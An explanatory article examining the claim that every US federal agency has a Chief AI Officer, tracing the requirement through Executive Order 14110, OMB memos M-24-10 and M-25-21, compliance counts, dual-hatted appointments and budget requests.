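# The claim that every US federal agency now has a Chief AI Officer

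## What agencies were told to do, October 2023 to March 2024

A Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is the official whom a US federal agency designates to coordinate its use of artificial intelligence, promote AI innovation and manage the risks. In March 2024 the White House gave agencies 60 days to designate one, and the claim that every federal agency now has a CAIO soon followed. By 20 October 2024, all 24 departments and large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 (the CFO Act agencies) had publicly disclosed their CAIO. Across the whole government, however, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found a disclosed CAIO at only 80 of 266 agencies as of that date, though an agency can designate someone without disclosing it.

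Designating a Chief AI Officer means formally assigning someone the role. An agency can do this without creating a new post or hiring anyone.

### How the instruction bound agencies

An executive order is a written directive from the president that binds officials in the executive branch who work under the president, within the limits of existing law. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). As is usual for executive orders, agencies were to carry it out consistent with applicable law and subject to available funds, and it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. A member of the public could not have relied on the order to sue an agency for lacking a Chief AI Officer.

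The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, turns such orders into detailed rules. Its memos can rest on statutes as well as on the president's authority. OMB's response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cites the Advancing American AI Act and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directs OMB to send agency heads a memo on their use of AI. It also cites OMB's much older power to set government-wide policy on information technology.

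Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB answered that it had several ways of overseeing agencies and saw no need to commit in advance to penalties that neither the statutes nor the executive orders specified. An agency that missed the CAIO deadline would therefore have had to explain itself to OMB but faced no fixed penalty.

### From "responsible officials" to Chief AI Officers

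The Chief AI Officer post had a forerunner in the first Trump administration. Executive Order 13960 of 3 December 2020 gave each covered agency 30 days to specify the "responsible official(s)" who would coordinate its work on nine principles for trustworthy AI (Federal Register, 2020). These officials also had to approve agency plans to correct or retire AI applications that conflicted with the order. The order set no minimum rank for the officials and did not require them to have particular expertise. It did not cover the Department of Defense, the independent regulators or agencies wholly within the intelligence community.

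Section 10.1 of Biden's order gave OMB's director 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to have a CAIO within 60 days of its release. The order set the core of the job (coordination, innovation and risk) and left OMB to decide rank and reporting lines. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* dates the first federal CAIO mandate to this order.

Biden also told OMB's director to convene an interagency council on the government's own use of AI, which became the CAIO Council. Until an agency had a permanent CAIO, an official at about assistant secretary level was to represent it on the council. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the Department of Homeland Security as the first to appoint a CAIO, on the day Biden signed the order, and the Department of Justice as the second, on 22 February 2024.

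### What M-24-10 required

OMB published draft guidance on 1 November 2023 and took public comments until 5 December. It issued the final version, memo M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days. In the memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) directed the head of each agency to designate a CAIO within 60 days, by 27 May 2024. An agency that already had a CAIO had to evaluate whether that person needed more authority or whether to appoint someone else.

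Agencies had to report their Chief AI Officer's name to OMB, and to notify OMB within 30 days when the officer changed or the post fell vacant. The designation clause did not require them to publish the name. When commenters proposed that each agency's public compliance plan identify the officer responsible for each element, OMB declined, because a static list could cause confusion as staff and responsibilities changed. The fullest record of CAIOs was therefore the one agencies sent to OMB. Counting names on agency websites gives a minimum, and a low count does not by itself prove that agencies disobeyed.

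Young listed 21 duties for Chief AI Officers, on top of the core responsibilities in Biden's order. Ten concern coordination, including advising the agency head on AI, maintaining the annual inventory of the agency's AI uses, drawing up its plan for complying with the memo, and advising on money and staff. Four concern innovation, such as removing barriers to responsible AI use and making sure the agency shares its custom-built code. The other seven concern risk, including running a program to identify and manage the risks of AI, conducting risk assessments where necessary, and overseeing compliance.

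The memo required each Chief AI Officer to have the skills, knowledge, training and expertise to perform these duties, but it did not specify degrees or years of experience. Several commenters had asked for more specific requirements. OMB replied that the memo had to work for agencies that differ widely in size, mission and budget.

At CFO Act agencies, AI, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general", had to be "a primary role" of the officer, who could also have another primary role. In the next sentence, Young explicitly allowed agencies to choose an existing official, such as a Chief Information Officer (CIO), Chief Data Officer (CDO) or Chief Technology Officer (CTO), provided that person had significant expertise in AI and met the other requirements. Some commenters had accepted such dual roles only until agencies could build AI offices with full-time heads, but the final memo contains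 no such time limit. Most of the agencies that disclosed a CAIO went on to choose an existing official.

A CFO Act agency had to place its CAIO in the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top managers just below political appointees, or at an equivalent senior grade. At other agencies, the CAIO had to be at least a GS-15, the highest grade on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees. Young did not require CAIOs to report directly to the agency head, but they needed enough authority to do the job and a position high enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders, up to the deputy secretary or equivalent.

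Each CFO Act agency also had 60 days to convene an AI Governance Board of senior officials from areas such as cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, procurement and budget. The deputy secretary had to chair the board, and the CAIO had to be vice-chair. The full board had to meet at least twice a year. An existing committee could serve as the board if it met these conditions. In its fact sheet on the memo, the White House named Defense, Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, and State as departments that already had boards. Smaller agencies did not have to create one.

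### The power to waive rules and the duty to stop

The memo's strongest powers concern two categories of AI. AI is "rights-impacting" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It is "safety-impacting" when its output could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to both, including a written impact assessment, testing under realistic conditions and review by someone who had not helped build the system.

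Young gave the CAIO two ways to relax these rules. If an application was on the memo's list of uses presumed to be safety-impacting or rights-impacting, the CAIO could determine that it did not meet the definition, which exempted it from all the minimum practices. For an application that did meet the definition, the CAIO could waive one or more of the practices after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO could not delegate either decision, and had to assess the risks of the specific system and report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

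Commenters had objected that the waiver power left too much to one official's discretion, and some wanted no waivers at all. OMB kept the power but required agencies to certify annually that each waiver was still valid and to publish a summary of the reasons for it.

The CAIO could not shut down a system alone. The agency had to stop using non-compliant AI, and the CAIO had to work with the officials responsible for security authorization, procurement and legal matters to establish controls against such use. A CAIO could still cause a shutdown indirectly by refusing or revoking a waiver. The agency would then have to make the system comply, obtain an extension of up to a year from OMB, or stop using it.

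### Which bodies count as an agency

Whether "every agency" has a CAIO depends first on what counts as an agency, and the order and the memo define the word differently. Both start from the definition in 44 U.S.C. § 3502(1), which covers executive departments, military departments, government corporations, government-controlled corporations, other establishments in the executive branch (including the Executive Office of the President) and independent regulatory agencies. Biden's order excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Congress has made partly independent of the president, but M-24-10 includes them.

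| Body | Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | CAIO requirement in M-24-10 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian departments, such as the Treasury | Yes, if they had AI uses within its scope | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Defense | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agencies wholly within the intelligence community | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent regulatory agencies | No | No | Yes |
| Government Accountability Office and Federal Election Commission | No | No | No |
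| Congress and the federal courts | No | No | No |

Young explained in a footnote that the memo follows the two AI statutes, which use the broad definition. In her overview, she said that Executive Order 14110 required each agency to designate a CAIO. But the order did not cover independent regulators, so their obligation has to rest on the memo and the statutes behind it. The GAO (the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency) notes that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which uses the same statutory definition of a covered agency.

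M-24-10 exempts the intelligence agencies from the AI inventory and the minimum risk practices, and it does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. But the clause on designating a CAIO does not exempt them, so on its face the Central Intelligence Agency needed one, just as the Department of Agriculture did. The Department of Defense was also exempt from inventorying individual uses but still had to designate a CAIO.

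Whether a component of a department needs its own CAIO is harder to determine. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The natural reading is that the department's CAIO is responsible for it, because the CAIO's duties cover the whole agency and the rules on rank are written for an agency with a deputy secretary. The statutory phrase "other establishment in the executive branch" is loose enough to leave some room for argument. The military departments are an exception. The Army, Navy and Air Force are all part of the Department of Defense, but the statute names the military departments separately, so a literal reader would expect each to have a CAIO.

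The definition excludes Congress and the courts because they are not in the executive branch. The statute also excludes the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned laboratories that contractors run. It otherwise describes agencies mostly by type, so anyone who wants a total has to compile a list first, and the total depends on their choices.

### The announcement

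Presenting the memo to reporters on a press call, Vice President Kamala Harris said that "we have directed all federal agencies to designate a chief AI officer" (White House, *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The CDO Club, a trade site for data executives, quotes her slightly differently in *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Name Chief AI Officers (CAIOs)*, saying that the administration is "requiring" that "every federal agency" designate one. Both versions describe an instruction. Harris could not yet report compliance because the 60-day period had only just begun, and the White House fact sheet did not say how many agencies had a CAIO.

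Harris also stressed that the officers would oversee "all" AI technologies in their agencies. This went further than the memo, which leaves out AI in national security systems.

The first news reports mostly described an order to appoint chief AI officers. CBS News, in *White House orders federal agencies to name chief AI officers*, wrote that the White House "is ordering" agencies to name them. But Chalfant (2024), in the Semafor article *White House orders agencies to tap chief AI officers*, began by predicting that every federal agency "will soon have" one.

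## How many agencies had named someone, May 2024 to January 2025

The 60 days ended on 27 May 2024. Two days later, Axios (2024) reported in a policy newsletter that "across the federal government, agencies now have chief AI officers". OMB spokesperson Christina Wilkes had made a narrower claim to Axios, that the 24 CFO Act agencies had CAIOs, "as well as dozens of smaller agencies". As quoted, she did not say exactly how many smaller agencies had one or how many agencies in total had to comply.

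### From an order to an accomplished fact

Outright statements by officials or news outlets that every federal agency had a CAIO are hard to find. The Axios sentence comes closest. It does not use the word "every", but most readers would probably take it to mean every agency. The 29 May newsletter also said that agencies "have met a major deadline". It then reported that 24 agencies had officers in place by that deadline, but left out Wilkes's reference to smaller agencies. A second Axios newsletter did the same the next day. A reader of either could easily have concluded that the government had 24 agencies and that all of them had complied.

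Other statements that come close to the claim are also narrower than they look. The headline of GZERO Media's *Everyone has a Chief AI Officer now* refers mainly to companies. On the government, GZERO Media wrote only that just about every federal agency "needs to appoint" one. Two years later, Rea (2026), in *Checking In on the CAIOs*, a post on an events-marketing blog, wrote that "all major agencies have a publicly named CAIO" and that most of the others had someone doing the work. Limiting the statement to major agencies makes it much safer than the claim that every agency has a CAIO.

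On 27 June 2024, the trade site MeriTalk reported that OMB had released a roster of CAIOs the week before. It covered 55 agencies: the 24 CFO Act agencies and 31 smaller ones, including the Federal Trade Commission, the National Archives and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Four of the 24 large agencies had only an acting CAIO: the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Transportation, the Office of Personnel Management and the US Agency for International Development.

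Some of the officers had held the role for months. According to Axios, Eric Hysen had been CAIO at the Department of Homeland Security since September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order. Perkins Coie gives a later date for his appointment.

The roster gave a number where Wilkes had said "dozens", but it listed only agencies that had officers. Working out how many lacked one also requires a list of all the agencies that had to comply.

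### Two official assurances

Two government publications in the autumn of 2024 could give the impression that someone had checked whether every agency had designated a CAIO. The GAO, which published the first on 9 September, had not checked this. But it wrote on its summary page that "agencies fully carried out these 13 requirements" of Biden's order, and two of the 13 concern CAIOs.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full report, explains that the auditors chose the 13 from more than 100 requirements in the order because they were due by the end of March 2024, had government-wide implications for AI management and talent, and had clear deliverables. The deadline for designating a CAIO came two months later. The 13 requirements fell on a handful of central bodies, such as OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration, and these are the "agencies"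 that fully carried them out.

One of the two requirements that concern CAIOs was that OMB convene and chair the CAIO Council. OMB gave the GAO a meeting invitation showing that the council first met in December 2023, with a focus on the CFO Act agencies. That was more than five months before agencies had to have a CAIO, and an agency without one could send another senior official. OMB could therefore fully satisfy the requirement while many agencies had no CAIO.

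The other required OMB to issue guidance with nine specified elements, the first being an instruction to designate a CAIO at each agency. The GAO confirmed that M-24-10 contained all nine. This is good evidence that OMB gave the instruction, but not that agencies followed it.

The second assurance was broader. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), published on 30 October, announced that agencies had "completed on schedule each action" that the order had set for its first year, more than 100 in all. The CAIO deadline fell within that year, so a reader could reasonably take the statement to include the designations.

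However, the order had only directed OMB to issue guidance requiring CAIOs, which OMB did on 28 March 2024. On a literal reading, the White House could count the action as complete from that day, whatever agencies did next. Its wording fits this reading, since it wrote that OMB's policy "directs agencies to designate" CAIOs and that the administration had established the council. It did not say that every agency had complied or how many officers had been named, although the same list includes a count of over 250 AI practitioners hired into government.

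### The Stanford count

The most thorough public count comes from Wang and colleagues, a team from Stanford and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. They published it in January 2025, using information available on 20 October 2024, almost five months after the deadline.

They started their count with the 2018 edition of an ACUS sourcebook, which lists 286 executive agencies and subagencies. They removed bodies that no longer existed or that they judged to be outside the memo, which left 266. Their account of this step is confusing. In one sentence they say they excluded independent regulatory agencies because M-24-10 does not cover them, and in the next they say the memo explicitly includes them. They cannot have removed all of these agencies, because their results include the Securities and Exchange Commission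 and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

The sourcebook also omits some bodies, so Wang and colleagues left out the US Commission on Civil Rights and the Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation, both of which had CAIOs listed on AI.gov, the government's central AI website. Adding them would make little difference, bringing the count to 82 of 268, or 31 percent.

The search for names imitated what a member of the public might do. For each agency, the team:

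- checked the agency's website, including the AI page that OMB had told agencies to create
- searched AI.gov for the agency's name
- searched for "Chief AI Officer of" the agency on Google, where they examined the first five results, and on Perplexity, an AI-powered search engine
- looked for names in the compliance plans that agencies had to publish by 24 September 2024

When sources conflicted, they preferred the most recent and authoritative one. They counted acting officers as well as permanent ones.

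Of the 266 agencies, 80 (30 percent) had publicly disclosed a CAIO. The rate varied widely with agency size. Among 11 independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees, not counting the CFO Act agencies, nine had disclosed one. The exceptions were the FCC and the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees government-funded international broadcasters.

| Group, as of 20 October 2024 | With a disclosed CAIO | Total | Share |
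|---|---|---|---|
| CFO Act agencies | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Other large independent agencies | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| Both groups of large agencies together | 33 | 35 | 94% |
| All other agencies and components | 47 | 231 | 20% |
| Every agency and component on the list | 80 | 266 | 30% |

The fourth row is calculated by subtracting large agencies from the totals. Of the 80 agencies with a disclosed CAIO, 33 were large, leaving 47 among the 231 agencies that remain when the 35 large ones are subtracted from all 266. Disclosed CAIOs were therefore in place at 94 percent of large agencies and 20 percent of the rest on the same day.

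One of the 11 large independent agencies, the Government Publishing Office, is in the legislative branch, so M-24-10 probably did not apply to it. Without it, the rate for large agencies would still be 94 percent (32 of 34).

### Parent agencies and their components

Most of the 266 entries are components, such as the Food and Drug Administration, that belong to a larger agency. The rest are parent agencies, which do not. Wang and colleagues found that 30 percent of all entries had a disclosed CAIO, compared with 76 percent of parent agencies.

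The paper does not give the numbers behind the 76 percent, but they can be estimated. Elsewhere, its count of compliance plans covers 86 parents. If the same total applies here, about 65 parents had disclosed a CAIO and about 21 had not. The other 15 or so disclosed CAIOs would then belong to components, and the list would contain about 180 components. On these assumptions, the rate was 94 percent for large parents, 63 percent for smaller parents (32 of 51) and 8 percent for components.

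The natural reading of M-24-10 is that a department's CAIO is also responsible for its components. On that reading, a component without its own officer does not violate the memo, and the 30 percent figure greatly overstates non-compliance. All 15 cabinet departments had a CAIO, so all their components would count as covered. If every component on the list had a parent with a disclosed CAIO, coverage would reach about 245 of 266, or 92 percent. This is an upper limit, because some components' parents may not have disclosed a CAIO.

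Wang and colleagues report that the "predominant understanding" was that components had to designate their own officers, though they call the point ambiguous. In support, they note that AI.gov listed some components separately, such as the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. This is weak evidence, because those components could have named officers without being required to. Inspectors general are also unusually independent of the departments they audit, so their offices have more reason than an ordinary bureau to name their own.

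Agencies' handling of compliance plans suggests otherwise. OMB had not specified whether components needed separate plans, and Wang and colleagues found that 173 smaller agencies and bureaus relied on a parent organization's plan. Components of the Departments of Homeland Security and Labor, for example, referred to the departmental plan. If agencies treated the CAIO requirement similarly, the 76 percent figure is the better measure of how many bodies had done what M-24-10 asked, though it is still well short of every agency.

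### Agencies with no name on the public record

All these figures measure disclosure, which M-24-10 did not require. Wang and colleagues write that in "multiple instances" agencies had designated a CAIO without updating their official web pages. They believe the true rate of appointment was probably "much higher" than the public record suggests.

The government's public list on AI.gov included CAIOs or compliance plans for 69 of the 266 agencies (26 percent). It omitted at least 11 of the agencies where Wang and colleagues found a CAIO.

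Out-of-date web pages may not explain every missing name, however. Compliance plans offer a rough check, because agencies did have to publish those or, if they neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memo, a statement saying so. By 20 October, nearly four weeks after the deadline, 55 of the 86 parent-level units (64 percent) had published either a plan (42) or a statement (13). Some smaller agencies had therefore missed a deadline that plainly applied to them, and some may have missed the CAIO deadline too. An agency with no AI would have had little practical reason to hurry, although the memo did not exempt it.

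Agencies still complied far better than they had with a 2019 executive order from the first Trump administration. Only five of the 40 agencies that order required to publish plans on AI regulation did so.

Short notice explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues point out that by October 2024, agencies had known about the CAIO requirement for about a year, counting from Biden's order and OMB's draft guidance. But they could not establish whether the FCC and the US Agency for Global Media had no CAIO or had not announced one.

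## What the title added to existing jobs

Agencies mostly chose existing officials as CAIOs, and their budget requests suggest that few planned to give them many new staff. This partly supports the common criticism that many CAIOs were existing technology chiefs who received an extra title with little new authority or staff. But fewer than a third of the officers were CIOs, and M-24-10 gave CAIOs powers that no CIO had held before.

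### Who agencies chose

Wang and colleagues identified 80 CAIOs in October 2024, of whom 71 (89 percent) were dual-hatted, meaning they also held another principal job. At least 23 of the 80 (29 percent) were also CIOs, 12 (15 percent) were CDOs and five (6 percent) were CTOs. These groups overlap. For example, Mark Gray of the Federal Trade Commission was CAIO, CIO and CDO at once.

Most CAIOs therefore held another job too, but most were not CIOs. On these figures, at most 40 of the 71 dual-hatted officers were CIOs, CDOs or CTOs, and fewer if anyone held two of those posts. At least 31 had some other job, such as a deputy post.

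Wang and colleagues considered only each officer's previous job, and by that measure only the Department of Justice chose someone from outside government. Its CAIO, Jonathan Mayer, had been a professor of computer science and public affairs, though he had worked in government before that. He was also the department's Chief Science and Technology Advisor.

The Stanford figures are much better evidence of where the officers came from than a study from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that seems to contradict this picture. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that only 19 percent of the CAIO Council's members under Biden had come from a government job, compared with 89 percent under Trump. But they classified Biden-era members by the job they held before joining the council and Trump-era members by their current job, which for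 a serving official is normally in government. Their lists of 17 and nine members also include two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, who were not CAIOs.

### Combined posts in 2025 and 2026

Combined posts remained common after the change of administration. The trade site FedScoop published a roster of 17 officials in 2025, and GovCIO Media updated its own in October 2026. The table's last column counts job titles at the 16 CFO Act agencies for which GovCIO Media names an officer, sometimes tentatively.

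| Other post held by the CAIO | Wang and colleagues, October 2024 (80 officers) | FedScoop, 2025 (17 officers) | GovCIO Media, October 2026 (16 officers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO | 23 (29%) | 5 (29%) | 3 (19%) |
| CDO or other data chief | 12 (15%) | 5 (29%) | 4 (25%) |
| CTO | 5 (6%) | 3 (18%) | 2 (13%) |

The Stanford figures include many small agencies, so the differences between columns do not establish a trend. CIOs were a minority in all three columns. At the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, the officer holds a single post as chief digital and AI officer. That officer does not appear in any row of the last column.

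Some of the titles have also changed. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, now has an acting chief super intelligence officer, who is also its acting CIO. Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", but some still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

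*Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats*, a GovCIO Media & Research article updated in July 2026, gives a higher figure, reporting overlap in one or more chief technology roles at at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments. Some of these overlaps do not involve the CAIO. At the Department of Justice, for instance, the chief information security officer also directs the cybersecurity staff. The article's table lists eight departments where the CAIO held another post.

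The same article cites a survey by the nonprofit Data Foundation and the consulting firm Deloitte, in which 30 percent of responding federal CDOs were also CAIOs in 2025. The survey went to 189 people and had a 12 percent response rate, so the 30 percent represents about seven of roughly 23 respondents. It is also a share of CDOs, so it is not comparable with Stanford's finding that 15 percent of CAIOs were CDOs.

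Even the government-wide role went to someone with another job. As of July 2026, the Chief AI Officers Council's *Leadership & Members* page described the council's chair as the Federal Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. It named Gregory Barbaccia as the leader and listed his title as Federal Chief Information Officer. Barbaccia also had two roles at the General Services Administration.

### The case for and against combining jobs

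In *The New Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Role*, the research firm Forrester advised agencies not to "rush to appoint someone with an existing SES title", referring to the Senior Executive Service. It wanted them to consider outsiders too, because few people had direct experience of AI and the job would need long-term leadership.

M-24-10 allowed agencies to choose an existing official, and they had practical reasons to do so. Wang and colleagues interviewed at least six CAIOs anonymously between August and October 2024. Several described tight deadlines and no immediate budget or headcount for a new executive. Insiders already knew their agency's systems, data and uses of AI, which helped them comply on time. One interviewee said that organizations may resist creating another top post, and that choosing an insider causes less disruption.

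The interviewees' views varied with the size of their agencies. One thought a small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time officer. Gray, who held three posts at the Federal Trade Commission, told FedScoop that combining them "functionally" made sense because the duties overlapped. CAIOs at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated officer. One said inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the media, on top of the AI work, could strain someone with two jobs.

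Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their few interviews do not represent all CAIOs, but their reasoning is persuasive. Combining the CAIO role with another job is easiest to defend at a small agency that uses little AI, and harder at a large department, where M-24-10 required AI to be "a primary role" of the officer.

Taka Ariga, who was CAIO, CDO and director of enterprise data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management, told GovCIO Media & Research that combined roles can speed up decisions and make it clearer who is accountable. But Ariga also said that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not", and that constant urgent work could crowd out strategy. Without authority and capable teams, Ariga warned, such arrangements could become "bureaucratic Jenga", with titles that exist mostly for appearances.

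Nick Hart, president of the Data Foundation, sees an advantage in having one person responsible for both data and AI, particularly at smaller agencies, because that person understands the quality of the data an AI system depends on and does not have to coordinate with a separate office. Hart also said that chief data officers were cutting back on work with the public and the private sector, and took this as a sign that agencies were combining roles faster than they were adding resources. The evidence for the cutback comes from the same small survey.

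Large agencies had time to appoint dedicated officers by October 2026, yet at least nine of the 16 officers in the last column of the table were also CIOs, CTOs or data chiefs. The short deadline therefore cannot fully explain why agencies combined the jobs. Cost, convenience and the overlap between the jobs more likely explain why the arrangement has lasted.

### How much the officers knew about AI

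Most CAIOs had substantial experience in fields such as IT, cybersecurity and data governance. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 80 (56 percent) had identifiable technology experience outside government. They also found that a smaller group had held AI-focused roles, but they don't give a number.

Thirty-two of the officers had a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 34 had one in another field, and the team found no information for the other 14. Three officers, at the Department of Justice, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the Railroad Retirement Board, had doctorates in computer science. But degrees are a poor test of whether someone can do this job, and the team did not count certificates or informal training.

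Some of the officers themselves worried about expertise. One told the Stanford team that the CAIO Council had too little knowledge of AI. Three interviewees described a poor understanding of how AI differs from the traditional software that civil servants work with.

The most detailed criticism came from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization. In *From Policy to Practice*, Petrosyan and Akinwumi (2024) listed the expertise needed for each of the 21 duties in M-24-10. They included applied knowledge of AI for 13 duties, such as conducting risk assessments and waiving the minimum risk practices.

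The researchers wrote a benchmark job description based on the memo, 14 industry job descriptions for similar roles, senior government job listings, a survey with 38 responses and seven follow-up interviews. They looked at Chief AI Officers at 16 agencies, concentrating on eight that influence housing and lending. Most of the officers had strong records in leadership, public service and technology management, but their public profiles contained little evidence of applied AI expertise or of experience protecting civil rights when agencies use AI.

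This is a reasonable warning but weak evidence that the officers were unqualified. Petrosyan and Akinwumi relied on LinkedIn pages, agency biographies and other public sources, and they acknowledge that missing details may have made their assessment less accurate. They asked the shortlisted agencies for the CAIO job descriptions but received none. They circulated their survey partly among the alliance's own members, and 61 percent of the responses came from people affiliated with consumer rights groups.

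Their own figures also support a milder conclusion than the one they drew. They estimated that seven of the eight officers had between four and 17 years of experience in AI or technology. They gave no estimate for the eighth, a former chief financial officer at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The average for the seven is nine years, the same as the average experience "in AI or related domain" in the 14 industry job descriptions. The estimates do not separate AI from other technology, so they cannot show whether the officers had enough experience of AI itself.

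### Whether the title brought new authority

Under M-24-10, an existing chief information officer who became Chief AI Officer gained the power to waive the minimum risk practices, even if their rank and office stayed the same. "Little new authority" is therefore a wrong description of the memo.

Forrester considered the role's rank and authority unusually high. It contrasted the memo with OMB's 2019 instruction to appoint CDOs, which did not require them to be in the Senior Executive Service (SES). Forrester thought this had made the CDO role inconsistent across agencies. But its description of the CAIO as a "new SES position" overstates the change, because a CFO Act agency could comply by giving the role to someone already in the SES.

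Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at DoubleClick and AOL, told Axios in May 2024 that roles like Chief AI Officer (CAIO) "can just be for show" unless the people in them have real power. He said that CAIOs needed tools, staff, and the authority to build AI policies into their agencies' work and make sure people complied.

There is some evidence that agencies set up the structures around the role. Of the 42 compliance plans that Wang and colleagues examined, 37 mentioned an AI governance body, including 13 from agencies that did not have to create one. Some agencies also restricted how employees used AI. The Social Security Administration blocked general employee access to outside generative AI services, and the State Department required a person to review everything that generative AI produced. But the plans do not establish that the CAIO was responsible for these policies.

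CAIOs clearly received new authority, but evidence that they used their strongest powers is harder to find. The minimum risk practices took effect six weeks after the Stanford team's cutoff date, and OMB replaced the memo in April 2025. Wang and colleagues say they could assess formal compliance but not effectiveness. They concluded from their interviews that short reporting deadlines and a narrow focus on managing risk could encourage "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules without providing real leadership on AI.

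### Staff and money

The complaint about resources has better support. Wang and colleagues examined budget requests for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, and reported that about 65 percent of the 266 agencies had made no specific request for AI. The other 94 discussed AI activities, but only 60 gave them a separate budget line. If only those 60 are counted as having made a specific request, the share that made none rises to 77 percent. But the team found budget documents for only 240 agencies, so the count may miss some requests.

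Only 18 agencies (15 CFO Act agencies and three of their components) requested money specifically for the CAIO. Twenty requested staff to support the officer. Outside the Department of Defense, each of these requested the equivalent of one to nine full-time employees.

The average request for CAIO operations, excluding Defense, was about $270,000. The Department of Transportation requested $522,000 to support modernization and four positions in a new Chief Artificial Intelligence Office, according to an endnote in the Stanford paper (the main text gives $552,000). At that rate, about $130,000 per position, the average request would pay for roughly two people.

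The Department of Defense requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, about 1,600 times the average elsewhere. The request included $386 million for the office's mission and $49 million for staff, which was $95 million more for the mission and $1 million less for staff than the previous year's request. But the office dates from June 2022, almost two years before M-24-10, so most of the $435 million cannot be a result of the new title.

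All these figures are requests to Congress, which decides how much agencies can spend, so they don't show what any CAIO eventually received. They may also understate the resources available, because a CAIO who is also CIO can use the CIO's staff and budget. Agencies also had little chance to reflect the final memo, M-24-10, in their requests. Transportation's request, for example, is dated 8 March 2024, 20 days before OMB issued the memo.

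The compliance plans of September and October 2024 are more recent and also point to a shortage of resources. The Department of Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". The US Trade and Development Agency wrote that it had limited money and staff for AI. Only five of the 42 plans mentioned setting up an AI team, and another seven mentioned expanding one.

Resources were still a problem two years later at the Department of Agriculture, where the CAIO is also the CDO. The department was trying to "get smarter" about AI with fewer resources, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). One of its IT officials said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person overseeing AI.

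## What happened to the posts, January 2025 to December 2026

The requirement to have a Chief AI Officer survived the change of administration, but it became harder for the public to find out who the officers were. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In April, OMB issued memo M-25-21, which kept the requirement and gave agencies a new deadline of 2 June 2025. In October 2026, GovCIO Media could not identify the CAIO at five large agencies, including the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security.

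### How the requirement survived

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that Trump's repeal of Biden's order did not address what agencies had already done under it. OMB's memo M-24-10 also remained in force. On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for OMB to revise the memo, and OMB replaced it ten weeks later.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It told the head of each agency to "retain or designate" a CAIO within 60 days, so an agency that already had an officer could comply by keeping that person. The memo covers the same kinds of agency as M-24-10 and still leaves open whether a component needs its own officer.

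| Provision | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for having a CAIO | 27 May 2024 | 2 June 2025 |
| Minimum rank at CFO Act agencies | Senior Executive Service or equivalent | The same |
| Minimum rank at other agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| AI must be "a primary role" at CFO Act agencies | Yes | No such condition |
| Listed duties | 21 | 10 |
| Who can find that a presumed high-risk use is not high-risk | Only the CAIO | An "appropriate agency official", whom the CAIO can overrule |
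| Who can waive minimum risk practices | Only the CAIO | Only the CAIO |

The most important change for large agencies is that AI no longer has to be a primary part of the officer's role. M-25-21 still calls for "significant expertise in AI", but a department could now give the title to an official who spends little time on AI. The lower minimum rank makes the post easier to fill at small agencies, which have fewer senior staff.

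Vought combined several of the old duties, so the drop from 21 duties to 10 overstates how much was cut. One of the ten, on risk, has five parts, including tracking high-impact uses and overseeing compliance. Chief AI Officers keep their core coordination duties and their seat on the AI governance board.

Vought also merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI". The CAIO keeps the power to waive minimum practices. But other officials can now decide that a use on the memo's presumed high-impact list does not meet the definition, which previously only the CAIO could do. They have to notify the CAIO in writing. The CAIO can reverse the decision at any time, but that power only matters if the CAIO has the time and the will to use it.

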